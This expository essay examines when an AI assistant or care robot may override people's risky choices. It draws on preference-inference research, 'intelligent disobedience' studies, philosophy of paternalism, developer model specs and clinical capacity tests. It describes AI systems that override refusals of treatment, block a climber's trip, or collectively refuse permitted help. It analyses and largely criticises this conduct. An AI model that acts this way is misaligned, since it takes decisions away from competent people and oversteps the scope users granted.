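Another advantage of a maximum likelihood robot is that a wrong guess about β doesn't change what it does, which isn't guaranteed for the theoretically optimal robot. But if the maximum likelihood robot knows only about survival, it concludes from the man's first refusal that he wants to die, and so it defers to him.

### A mistake or an unusual value

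The AI can't work out what the man wants just by watching him for longer, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a *reward*, meaning what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The AI sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

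The man may value his faith above his life and reason well, or value his life most and reason badly about medicine. He may even want the opposite of everything he seems to want and always choose the actions least likely to get it. With the right assumptions about how he turns his values into actions, all three explanations predict exactly the same actions in every situation, so no amount of watching him could tell them apart.

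The poker example is easier to believe. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. This makes sense if she wants the money and is going by the odds. It also makes sense if she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help much here. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's complexity. Some absurd explanations, such as that a man wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, are also close to the simplest available. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these, but this is open to doubt, since a complicated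 account of a man may still be the shortest one that fits. Their point about reversed explanations holds even if the conjecture is wrong.

People regularly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply: beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. An AI needs some of these too. In the antibiotic example, the designer supplied them by choosing the features, the starting probabilities and β.

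They also point out a troubling implication of the case for disobedient robots. If a robot should do whatever best serves a person's preferences, it should take control away from anyone who pursues those preferences badly. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. The two-feature robot doesn't capture it either. If a man has no religious objection but wants to make his own medical decisions, the robot would classify him as either mistaken or suicidal unless it had a third feature to represent that wish.

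### What a capacity finding could supply

A finding that the man has capacity looks like the kind of outside assumption the AI needs. It is a judgement about his planner, that he is able to make this decision and so his choice is good evidence of what he wants. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the designer could use the finding to set β. With β at 1, the two-feature robot assigned a 56% probability to refusing being right for him. If a doctor found him badly confused and the designer raised β to 3, the probability after the same refusal would be only 15%, and the robot would override him.

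A finding of capacity doesn't show that this particular decision is right by the man's own standards, because someone who is able to decide can still believe a false rumour. If the finding only lowers β, the robot will sometimes override people who have capacity, since it defers every time only to someone who never makes mistakes. To protect them, the designer has to add a rule that a capable person's refusal is final, even when the robot is fairly sure the refusal is a mistake. An estimate of what the man wants can't justify that rule by itself, because the rule is meant to apply when the estimate contradicts his refusal.

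A finding that he lacks capacity gives the AI less reason to rely on his refusal, but it doesn't show that he wants the drug. A devout man who becomes delirious is probably still devout. The AI has to learn what he wants from other evidence, such as what he said last month.

The assessor also brings normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These findings give some reason to worry that an assessor who finds a belief strange will be quicker to call it confused, though none of the research was about capacity.

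### Newer work on learning what people want

Models of this kind, in which a person knows the goal and a machine has to infer it while helping, are called *assistance games*. More recent work has made the machines better at inferring goals, but has also shown how easily they become overconfident.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot suspects the person wants one at the side and one on top. If the person puts a block at the side, that fits either shape, so the robot learns little and puts its own on top. If the person puts a block on top, the robot puts its own at the side. Either way, they build the wrong shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person does on that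 turn can correct it.

The same arithmetic applies to a patient with a tablet in front of him. Suppose that if he is willing to take it today, he is equally likely to take it now or later, and if he never wants it, he will leave it. A robot that initially puts the chance of "never" at 20% will raise it only to 33% when he leaves the tablet alone, so it will offer the tablet again later.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that treats a person's actions as deliberate messages. A person who wanted one block on top could have put it there and removed all doubt, so when the person puts a block at the side, the robot concludes that both belong at the side. They prove that in some games the robot can identify the goal this way in a single step, whatever it believed beforehand. In these games, every goal needs its own signal, and the person must lose nothing by sending it.

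This would help a patient whose robot is too sure that he wants to live. But the proof is for the limiting case of a perfectly rational person who knows the goal and signals it on purpose. A man who refuses because he is mistaken about the drug will signal his refusal as clearly as one who refuses out of conviction, and a man who has forgotten the tablet isn't signalling anything.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that assistance games can work on a much larger scale. Its assistant helps people build houses in the computer game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs they have in mind. When the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and broke the other extra blocks. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a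 human helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

In the same experiments, a simulated builder designed to be roughly noisily rational predicted real people's actions poorly. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The assistant worked best when its designers trained it with simulated people who combined planning with habits copied from real players. If noisy rationality describes people badly when they are building a house in a game, it is a weak basis for deciding that someone refused treatment by mistake.

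### Robots that disobey for good reasons

Some researchers want robots to disobey more often. Their usual model is the guide dog, which refuses to step into the road when a car is coming. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI teammates should have this ability, and describes it in five steps. The AI keeps a standing goal such as the person's safety, works out what the person wants now, infers how they plan to get it, checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal, and then responds to any conflict, perhaps by suggesting another plan, asking a question or overriding the order.

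A guide dog that disobeys an order to step in front of a car is a poor model for most refusals of treatment. The handler wants to live and doesn't know about the car, so the dog is acting on information the handler would want. An AI can tell a man about his infection, and if he still refuses treatment, it can't justify overriding him on the grounds that he didn't know. The dog also disobeys by standing still, while a robot would have to do something to the man's body to override him.

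Mirsky is more cautious about medicine, saying that social and ethical considerations favour designs that err on the side of compliance in sensitive areas such as surgery and mental health. Mirsky also recommends studying disobedience first in settings where the AI and the people share all their objectives. A man who refuses a life-saving drug does not share all his objectives with an AI whose standing goal is his safety.

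*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models guide-dog disobedience as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader proposes actions, and the follower, who can see dangers that the leader can't, either obeys or blocks each one. The follower earns 1 point for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one or allowing a harmful one. It earns nothing for getting the leader to the goal. If a safe path to the goal exists, the pair reach it when both play optimally. Otherwise they are in a "safety trap", where the follower can keep blocking harmful actions forever and the leader never arrives.

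In this game, no action can both reach the goal and do harm, and the modeller decides in advance which actions count as harmful. The climber's ascent is dangerous, but it is also the goal of her trip. If the modeller labels the ascent harmful, the climber starts in a safety trap, and her assistant earns a point every time she asks to go.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a benchmark for disobedience, in which a simulated robot receives orders of uncertain risk. It can obey, ask a question, propose something safer, or decline in one of four ways, from a flat no to an explanation with sympathy or an alternative. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70.2% of the risky orders. One that declined whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold did so on 25.8%, and four kinds of trained robot did so on less than 2%. With unfamiliar simulated users and extra disturbances,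 the trained robots caused harm on between 8.3% and 11.4%, even though they declined far more orders. When one robot could no longer ask questions or propose alternatives, its rate of harm in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

They also asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in ten written scenarios. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average trust rating was 2.84 for robots that obeyed, 6.11 for those that declined with sympathy and 6.20 for those that declined and offered an alternative.

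This is decent evidence that people don't mind a robot refusing a dangerous request. But every scenario involved a clearly risky order, such as lifting a crate above the robot's rated capacity, and none involved a person who wanted the robot to leave them alone. People who trust a robot that won't lift the crate might feel differently about one that ignores a request to be left alone.

### When obeying is fatal

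Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience because their models of people will be wrong. This reason applies equally to a man refusing treatment for a deadly infection and to someone ordering coffee. If a robot's model leaves out a person's faith, the robot will be confidently wrong about what the person wants in either case.

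However, their analysis leaves out fatal orders. It treats each step as independent of the last, so a robot that wrongly obeys does badly in one step and keeps learning. But a man who dies of his refusal gives no more orders to learn from. The robot can't use fatal refusals for its ten-order trial period, though it can learn from low-stakes choices, such as whether he fasts or turns down painkillers. Those choices might reveal his faith, but they might reveal nothing if his objection to medicine never comes up until he needs some.

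An AI that plans ahead has a further reason to override him. If it treats him and is wrong, he will be alive to tell it so, but if it defers and is wrong, it can't correct the mistake. On this reasoning, his later protest is useful information. For him, though, forced treatment may be just as final as death, because he can't go back to never having taken the drug. The AI will take that into account only if its designer built it to do so.

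Under noisy rationality, by contrast, higher stakes make the robot more inclined to believe that a person means his refusal, as long as it can think of some reason for refusing. In the antibiotic example, a man who wants to live refuses by mistake 4.7% of the time when the weight on survival is 3, but 0.25% of the time when it is 6, because mistakes in this model become rarer as their consequences get worse. That assumption is reasonable for slips of the tongue but hard to defend for delirium and false rumours, which don't become less common when the decision matters more.

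The case for erring towards obedience is strongest when the man is clear-headed, knows what the infection will do and has refused more than once. If he might be delirious, the same policy could let him die because of a mistake, and the AI can't tell from his orders alone which situation it is in.

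## Protecting competent adults from their own choices

Suppose the AI can tell that the climber planning a solo winter ascent is rested, sober and sane. She knows that one attempt in fifty is fatal, she has wanted to do it for years, and nobody is pressing her to go. The AI has no mistake to correct. If it stops her anyway, that is hard paternalism, which means interfering with an informed, voluntary and competent choice for the chooser's own good.

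Most of the philosophy on this subject is about what governments may do to citizens. The arguments also apply to an assistant that controls the permit and the transport, though some of them are weaker in that case.

### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against hard paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle allows society to use power over a competent adult against their will only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill restricted the principle to people with mature faculties, so it doesn't cover children. The principle still lets people warn the climber, argue with her and beg her not to go, as long as the decision stays hers.

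Mill thought that people usually know their own circumstances better than outsiders do, and care more about how their lives turn out, so outsiders who interfere tend to get it wrong. This argument is weaker when the outsider is an AI that has read ten years of the climber's messages and understands avalanches better than she does. But Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging their life is the best one because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself, and that argument applies however much the AI knows about the climber.

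Mill's most famous example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill lets any bystander seize the man and turn him back. He argues that this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only dangerous, and not certain to give way, Mill holds that only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Bystanders should then warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

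The climber's 2% is a danger she knows about, so on Mill's view the assistant has done its job once it has warned her. The case of the man who refuses the antibiotic looks closer to the certain one, since he will probably die. But the bystander may grab the man on the bridge because that man doesn't know he is about to fall and doesn't want to. The man with the infection knows he will probably die, and although he would rather live, he won't break with his faith to do it.

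### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's bridge example into a general theory in "Legal Paternalism" (1971) and *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted soft paternalism, which permits interference with a dangerous choice only because the choice may not be informed, voluntary or competent, and he rejected hard paternalism. He doubted that soft paternalism counted as paternalism, since it protects people from harms they haven't really chosen.

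Nearly everything then depends on what makes a choice voluntary. Feinberg's model of a perfectly voluntary choice has roughly these conditions:

- The chooser is competent.
- Nobody is forcing or threatening her.
- Nobody is manipulating her in subtler ways.
- She is not ignorant of the relevant facts or mistaken about them.
- She is not in a state that temporarily distorts her judgement, such as exhaustion, rage, severe pain or intoxication.

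Hardly any real choice fully meets all of these conditions, so Feinberg asked whether a choice was voluntary *enough*. In his view, the riskier the act and the harder its harm is to undo, the more voluntary the choice has to be before other people must leave it alone.

The climber meets this standard well. An expedition takes months to prepare, and every booking and training run is more evidence that she means it. If she had asked her assistant to arrange the whole trip at midnight on the day her marriage ended, it would have had good reason to check with her again in the morning.

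But a standard that rises with the stakes can rise too high. No one knows everything about a risk. A climber, for example, can't know the exact state of the snow on a slope she hasn't reached. If the assistant demands complete knowledge because a risk is fatal, no fatal risk will count as voluntary, and soft paternalism will forbid everything that hard paternalism forbids. A standard this high would favor the retired teacher's care robot.

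Feinberg guarded against this by distinguishing "voluntary" from "reasonable". He judged the reasonableness of a risk by the likelihood and severity of the harm, how likely the risk is to achieve its purpose, how much that purpose is worth, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. People can voluntarily take risks that are unreasonable on every count, and a soft paternalist has to let them. A limit on the probability of death leaves out the purpose and the alternatives.

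### Reasons to stop her anyway

Some people think it settles the matter that death ends all later choice. Their argument runs:

1. We should respect the climber's choices because it is valuable for her to run her own life.
2. If she dies, she can never run her own life again.
3. Stopping her takes away one choice and leaves her all the others.
4. So anyone who wants her to run her own life should stop her.

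Mill himself seems to give this some support. He held that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give all of it up.

But the argument treats self-rule as a quantity that the assistant should maximise. Nozick's distinction between goals and constraints matters again here. If the value of running her own life is a reason for others not to take decisions away from her, the assistant can't honour that value by taking one away. The slavery example doesn't help much either, because a slave who lives on for decades under someone else's orders seems more like a climber whose assistant won't let her out than one who has died.

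The third premise is also false in her case, because the same reasoning would justify stopping her next climb and every one after it. If she can otherwise expect to live fifty more years, a 2% risk of death shortens her life by one year on average, whereas a standing ban takes away fifty years of climbing. For the man with the infection, the third premise is nearly true. He could take tablets for a week and then return to his life, though having taken them may still trouble his conscience. So this argument is stronger against the patient than against the climber, and in his case the reply depends almost entirely on treating his self-rule as a constraint.

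Regret is another reason to intervene. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. His example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later.

Parfit's argument works for smoking because the smoker's later self suffers the harm. If the climber falls to her death, no later self has to live with the result. She has a 49 in 50 chance of coming home, and if she does, she will probably be glad she went. Frostbite and spinal injuries fit his argument better, since they can leave her with decades of regret. But regretting how a gamble turned out doesn't show that it was a bad gamble, and people also regret climbs they never attempted.

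The usual argument for treating patients against their will is that they will be grateful later, and sometimes they are. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas blinded Dax Cowart and burned most of his body. He begged to be allowed to die, and a psychiatrist judged him competent, but his doctors went on treating him for more than a year. Cowart later became a lawyer, married, and said he was happy to be alive, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will. If a person can be glad of the result and still have been wronged, an AI can't treat expected gratitude as permission.

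Gerald Dworkin made a subtler argument, based on consent, in "Paternalism" (1972). He argued that rational people know they are sometimes weak, rushed or foolish, so they would agree in advance to limited interference as a kind of insurance. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any orders he gave once he heard the Sirens.

Odysseus actually gave the order, however, whereas Dworkin's argument concerns what people *would* agree to. A keen climber wouldn't buy insurance against climbing, but she might well agree to a narrower rule, such as one that stops her assistant booking transport when the avalanche forecast is "high", however much she pleads on the day. The assistant can ask her in the summer. If she agrees, it will be enforcing her own rule, and if she refuses, it shouldn't act as though a wiser version of her had agreed. Appealing to what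 someone would have agreed to makes more sense for patients, because illness can strike before anyone has thought to ask them. But it doesn't justify overriding the man with the infection, since his long-held beliefs are the nearest thing to an advance answer, and they imply that he would refuse.

Dworkin hedged the argument heavily. He put the burden on the authorities to prove how harmful the activity is and how likely the harm is. If they can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must do so, even at great expense. An AI that can send the climber hourly snow reports and keep a rescue team informed of her position has many alternatives to try before locking the door.

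Suppose next that the climber has a six-year-old son. Her death would harm him, and Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that if a man drinks so much that he can't support his family, society may punish him for failing his family, but not for drinking. The argument from harm to the son therefore doesn't support paternalism, and it gives no reason to stop a climber without children. It does give the mother's assistant a reason to ask about life insurance and guardians before it asks about the climb.

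American judges have disagreed about whether having a child limits a patient's right to refuse treatment. In 1963 a federal judge in Washington authorised blood transfusions for a Jehovah's Witness who was refusing them, partly because she had a seven-month-old baby. But in *Fosmire v. Nicoleau* (1990), New York's highest court held that being a parent did not take away a patient's right to refuse. It observed that the state doesn't forbid parents to do dangerous things merely because their children might be left orphans. By that reasoning, a mother who is free to climb mountains should also be free to refuse a transfusion, and it is hard to see a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

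Sarah Conly's argument in *Against Autonomy* (2013) is the most serious of these, because it starts from what people themselves want. Psychologists have found that people misjudge risks in predictable ways, such as being too optimistic about their own chances and giving too little weight to the distant future. People therefore often choose badly by their own standards, and Conly concludes that governments should sometimes force them to choose better, for instance by banning cigarettes. She would allow coercion only if the activity conflicts with people's long-term ends, the coercion works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it is the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

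For the climber, the argument probably fails at the first condition, because climbing is one of her ends rather than a poor means to another, like a long retirement. She might still be misjudging the odds. If she thinks the risk is one in five hundred and it is actually one in fifty, her assistant should tell her so, which needs no force. The case is harder if she hears the figure and repeats it correctly, but privately believes that it applies to other climbers and not to her.

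She may be right, because the figure is an average over everyone who tried, including people with less skill and worse weather. A legislature can reasonably use averages to make a rule for millions of smokers, but an AI that overrides one woman needs grounds for thinking that *she* is mistaken. Its decision also lacks most of what makes a public ban tolerable, such as open debate beforehand and a chance to vote it out afterwards.

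Conly's argument has more force for a patient who very much wants to live but refuses a drug because of a false rumour, since his refusal defeats his own aim. The argument has no force for the man with religious objections, unless someone is prepared to tell him that he is wrong about what God wants.

### What a risk limit would forbid

BASE jumpers parachute from cliffs, buildings and other fixed objects. *How Dangerous Is BASE Jumping?* (Søreide, Ellingsen and Knutson, 2007) examined the records of 20,850 jumps from the Kjerag massif in Norway over eleven years. Nine were fatal, or about one in 2,317.

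An AI that must keep a jumper's risk of death below 1% a year would have to stop her after 23 jumps, assuming every jump carries the Kjerag average risk and nothing else can kill her. A limit of 5% would allow 118 jumps, and a limit of 0.1% would allow two. The AI must prevent the 24th jump even though it is no more dangerous than the first, and she may be better at it by then, because the limit applies to the whole year. The climber's single ascent carries about as much risk as 47 jumps.

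Real people also face other risks. An average 75-year-old has more than a 1% chance of dying within the year even if she never goes near a cliff, so the same limit would rule out any additional risk, even that of using the stairs.

In a 1972 article, Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, used the phrase "dignity of risk" for what a limit like this leaves out. He had seen services in Scandinavia that let disabled people live with ordinary hazards, and he came to think that overprotection, however kindly meant, smothers people, takes away their hopes and can dehumanise them.

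Mill's principle protects people with mature faculties, while Perske's idea extends to people whose faculties everybody doubted. If he was right, taking risks can be good for someone who would fail a test of capacity, and an AI shouldn't automatically return to minimising the probability of death when someone fails one. But Perske was asking for the normal risks of work, travel and friendship. A solo winter ascent isn't one of those, so the case for it has to rest on the climber's competence and on what the mountain means to her.

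### Is it fair to treat the patient differently?

Nobody assesses climbers' capacity before they set off, but a psychiatrist may well assess a patient who refuses a life-saving drug. Part of this difference is principled. Infection, pain and fear can directly distort the patient's judgement, and the patient may have had an hour to decide, while the climber had a year. On Feinberg's account, those are good reasons to look harder at how voluntary the refusal is. The stakes also differ, because the patient will probably die and the climber probably won't.

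The law generally lets competent patients refuse even life-saving treatment, but many countries make motorcyclists wear helmets, and the US National Park Service forbids BASE jumping without a permit. The helmet laws are hard paternalism, and most people put up with them. A plausible reason is that a helmet is a minor inconvenience and still lets the rider ride. Banning an ascent stops the climber from doing what he set out to do, and forcing a drug on a patient does something to his body that he may find unbearable. A designer could therefore let the AI insist on small precautions that leave the person's purpose intact, such as refusing to book a climb unless the climber carries a beacon, but not on measures that defeat that purpose. This would still be paternalism, but the climber might not mind it much.

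People often admire mountaineers for risking their lives but worry about people who refuse medicine, and part of this difference is taste rather than principle. If an AI finds the mountaineer's refusal of protection admirable but treats the patient's as a symptom, when both are equally clear about what they are doing, it has probably picked this up from its designers or its training data.

### What AI researchers have added

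London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that to benefit people, an AI must make them better able to advance their own life plans and well-being while upholding their fundamental rights. They list unjustified paternalism among the ways an AI can fail, along with coercion, deception, exploitation and domination.

An assistant that keeps the climber at home fails the first of the two demands, because the ascent is part of her plan. Forcing treatment on the patient who believes the rumour might advance his plan, which is to live, so only the demand about rights rules it out. A designer who adopted only the first demand would hold a view close to Conly's.

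*Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI should resist people's stated preferences. The question is more open for a user who says at two in the morning that she wants to keep scrolling than it is for the climber. The user has perhaps not told the AI much about what she wants, while the climber has told hers the same thing for a year and spent her savings on it.

### What developers tell their models

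Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude may voice concern when someone like the climber chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, but the decision belongs to that person. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can work out what is good for them.

The constitution also warns about protective rules in general. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this did the person no good, Claude might draw the broader lesson that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to recite the fatality rate at every mention of a mountain could learn the same lesson.

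OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose latest version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the guidance around five values. One is human agency, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes its aim as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

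*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that bears closely on Parfit's and Dworkin's arguments. The model should consider how users might respond to information they lack or consequences they have overlooked. It may point out, for instance, that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what a user might decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI warns that a model that privately settles what somebody "really" wants risks paternalism "or worse".

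The climber's assistant may therefore remind her that she swore off solo climbing last winter, but it may not cancel her permit on the grounds that she would thank it. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. The angry email is a fair example, because its sender will be alive next week to regret it and apologise.

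OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October 27 version) has more specific rules on physical danger. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the main changes made since then, and they don't include changes to either of the two rules relevant here. Mowshowitz also judges the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

One rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, but only by warning or advising the user. If a user on a video call is working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the model should interrupt and tell him to be careful. If he steps away from a lit stove, it should say nothing until there is smoke. When a user reports a stranger lingering outside her house at night, it should tell her how to call for help, and OpenAI marks the reply "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as overstepping. The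 model may not restrain anyone, even in a case like Mill's bridge, where Mill would have allowed it.

The rule has OpenAI's highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override it. The climber therefore probably can't switch off warnings about immediate danger, but the model will only warn her. Two other instructions in the same version also limit the model's power to overrule users. It may push back against a request that seems bad for the user, but it must respect the user's final decision. When carrying out a task, it must stay within the scope the user agreed to, with no exception for actions that seem in the user's best interest.

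The self-harm rule is stricter. The model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and it should respond just as protectively when the context strongly suggests a risk that the user hasn't stated. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has lost his job, can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. The model should express concern and suggest a crisis line instead of naming a shop. The rule has no exception for competent people who have thought their decision through, which makes it hard to defend as soft paternalism alone. (Requests for legal assisted dying raise further problems.) The climber differs from this user because she accepts a risk of death without seeking it. A model has to infer that from a few lines of text, so it may also suggest a crisis line to a climber who complains about losing her job before asking about ropes.

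Another example fits Feinberg's theory almost exactly. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Flying to Iceland is legal and quite safe, but the recommended reply offers no flights. It suggests rest and a conversation with someone the user trusts, because the user may be manic. The problem is the state the user is choosing in, since a rested user with the same plan would get the flights.

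OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a similar line based on age. Since December 2025, the company's models are supposed to refuse to take part in dangerous activities with users aged 13 to 17, offer safer alternatives, and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. Age is a crude measure of maturity, but Mill drew the line in much the same place.

These documents record what the companies are aiming at. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave accordingly.

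They also govern general assistants, which have no survival requirement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that even benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously, because the company values human autonomy. A care company that builds a product on such a model could add a survival requirement through its instructions, which outrank the user's. The protected person might then be the user with the least say. The 2026 revision makes this a little easier because, according to Mowshowitz, it moves the rule on limiting side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, where a business can explicitly override it. The person's remaining protection would depend on the higher-level rules and how the model applies them.

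### Declining to help and preventing

The two companies ask their models to do almost nothing in these cases except talk or decline to help. Declining to help someone is much easier to justify than preventing them from acting. A guide who won't lead a climb he thinks too dangerous isn't claiming the right to decide for the climber, who can hire another guide or go alone. He would be claiming that right if he slashed her tyres to stop her from going. An AI company may likewise have reasons for not wanting its product to supply a method of suicide that don't depend on showing that the user is incompetent.

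An AI that controls the only vehicle stops the climber by refusing to take her, and several AIs can have the same effect together. If a few models handle the permits, transport and hut bookings for a whole mountain range, and all of them refuse to help her, she can't go, even though none of them has physically restrained her.

Refusing to help can also make people less safe. The climber mostly wants information that would help her survive, such as the forecast, the state of the snow and the time she must turn back. An assistant that refuses because the trip is too dangerous leaves her to climb without any of this, and an AI that cares whether she lives has more reason than most to keep helping. OpenAI seems to accept this for smaller dangers. When a user shows a loose grip on a kitchen knife and asks for advice, OpenAI treats a reply that only sends him to a professional as a failure to help.

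Mill discussed a similar problem with the sale of poisons, which people buy for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would sometimes make the poison impossible to get and always make it expensive. But he saw no violation of liberty in requiring the seller to label the bottle, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the contents were poisonous. Similarly, the climber's assistant can put the one-in-fifty figure at the top of the itinerary and then book the taxi.

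## Testing whether a person can decide

The climber's assistant knew that she was rested, sober and sane, but a care robot looking after a man with a high fever doesn't know that about him. If he refuses an antibiotic, somebody has to find out whether he has the capacity to make that decision.

Capacity concerns one decision at one time. A man may lack the capacity to manage his savings but still be able to decide whether to take a tablet, and he may have capacity in the morning but not at night. No diagnosis rules out capacity in advance, as Kotze and Roos (2020) point out in *End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer*.

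### Four abilities

The American psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities, which clinicians now widely use:

- Understanding: the patient can take in what the doctor tells him about the illness, the treatment, and the risks and benefits.
- Appreciation: he recognises that this information applies to him.
- Reasoning: he can compare the options and their consequences in the light of what matters to him.
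- Expressing a choice: he can tell people what he has decided.

Grisso and Appelbaum's interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), gives up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. It has no pass mark. They did not mean the scores to settle whether somebody has capacity, and nobody has validated a cut-off, as Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*. So a designer can't have a robot run the interview and treat everyone who scores below, say, 14. A patient needs all four abilities, and a clinician still has to judge how much of each is enough.

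A good assessor first removes any obstacles she can. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) recommends checking for language barriers and treating reversible causes of incapacity. For the man with the fever, that might mean bringing his temperature down, finding his hearing aid and coming back after he has slept, if the infection leaves enough time.

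Suppose two men with the same infection refuse the same antibiotic. One has heard a false rumour that the drug kills people, and the other has belonged all his life to a faith that forbids medicines.

| Ability | Man who believes the rumour | Man with the religious objection |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Repeats accurately what the doctor said about the infection and the drug | Does the same |
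| Appreciation | Thinks he will recover in a week, and that the tablets are the real danger | Thinks he will probably die, and is sorry about it |
| Reasoning | Wants to live, so he avoids what he takes to be poison | Wants to live, but not by breaking with his faith |
| Expressing a choice | A clear no | A clear no, as on every earlier occasion |

The religious man passes easily, because he doesn't dispute any medical fact and the assessor needn't share his values. The other man seems to fail on appreciation, and his refusal defeats his own aim. The obvious next step is to address the rumour, perhaps by showing him where it came from or letting him talk to someone who has taken the drug. If he changes his mind, nobody has to judge his capacity.

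If he doesn't, a lot depends on why he believes it. According to Grisso and Appelbaum, a false belief counts against appreciation only if it seriously distorts reality, results from impaired thinking or emotion, and bears on the decision. If he believes a rumour that half his village also believes, his belief probably doesn't come from an impairment, but a suspicion that began on the second night of fever might. For the same reason, an assessor should hesitate to fail a religious man who expects God to heal him if his church taught him this long before he fell ill.

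Hospitals don't always look for an impairment. Ms. J, the Covid patient who refused a ventilator, could state a choice, seemed to understand her doctors and gave reasons. Her doctors put her chances of survival at 50% with the ventilator and almost zero without it, but she didn't accept that she could die. The ethics team thought this showed too little appreciation of her situation. It advised the doctors that if they seriously doubted her capacity, they should treat her as lacking it. It also advised them to help her name a surrogate, someone to decide for her. She named a daughter, who consented and then persuaded her to agree. Ms. J left intensive care a week later.

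The clinical ethicist who described the case for The Hastings Center attributed her incapacity to her false beliefs, not to a mental disorder. He asked whether the many Americans who shared those beliefs would also have lacked capacity in her position, but did not answer. A reader pointed out that if a shrewder patient had calmly said that a ventilator would take away her dignity, the doctors would probably have accepted her refusal. An AI that assesses people by talking to them would have the same weakness, since it would pass anyone who knew what to say.

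### The test in English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for England and Wales. A patient is presumed to have capacity, so anyone who thinks he lacks it has to establish that he does. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him decide have failed, or merely because his decision is unwise.

Under the Act's definition, a person lacks capacity for a decision when two conditions hold:

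1. He can't understand the relevant information, or can't retain it, or can't use or weigh it in deciding, or can't communicate his decision.
2. The reason is an impairment of, or disturbance in, the functioning of his mind or brain, even a temporary one.

A court decides on the balance of probabilities, so it can find that a patient lacks capacity only if that is more likely than not. Under the detailed rules, the patient only has to understand an explanation suited to him, in simple words or pictures if necessary. He needs to remember it only briefly, and he can answer by any means, including sign language.

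Under the second condition, the man who believes the rumour has capacity, however mistaken he is, if nothing is wrong with his mind or brain. Ms. J would have been a harder case in England, because a severe lack of oxygen can disturb the brain.

Under the Act's rule about unwise decisions, a man's refusal may be a reason to assess whether he can decide, but it can't prove that he is unable to. An AI built around survival would naturally treat it as proof. The robot that knew only about survival interpreted every refusal as an error.

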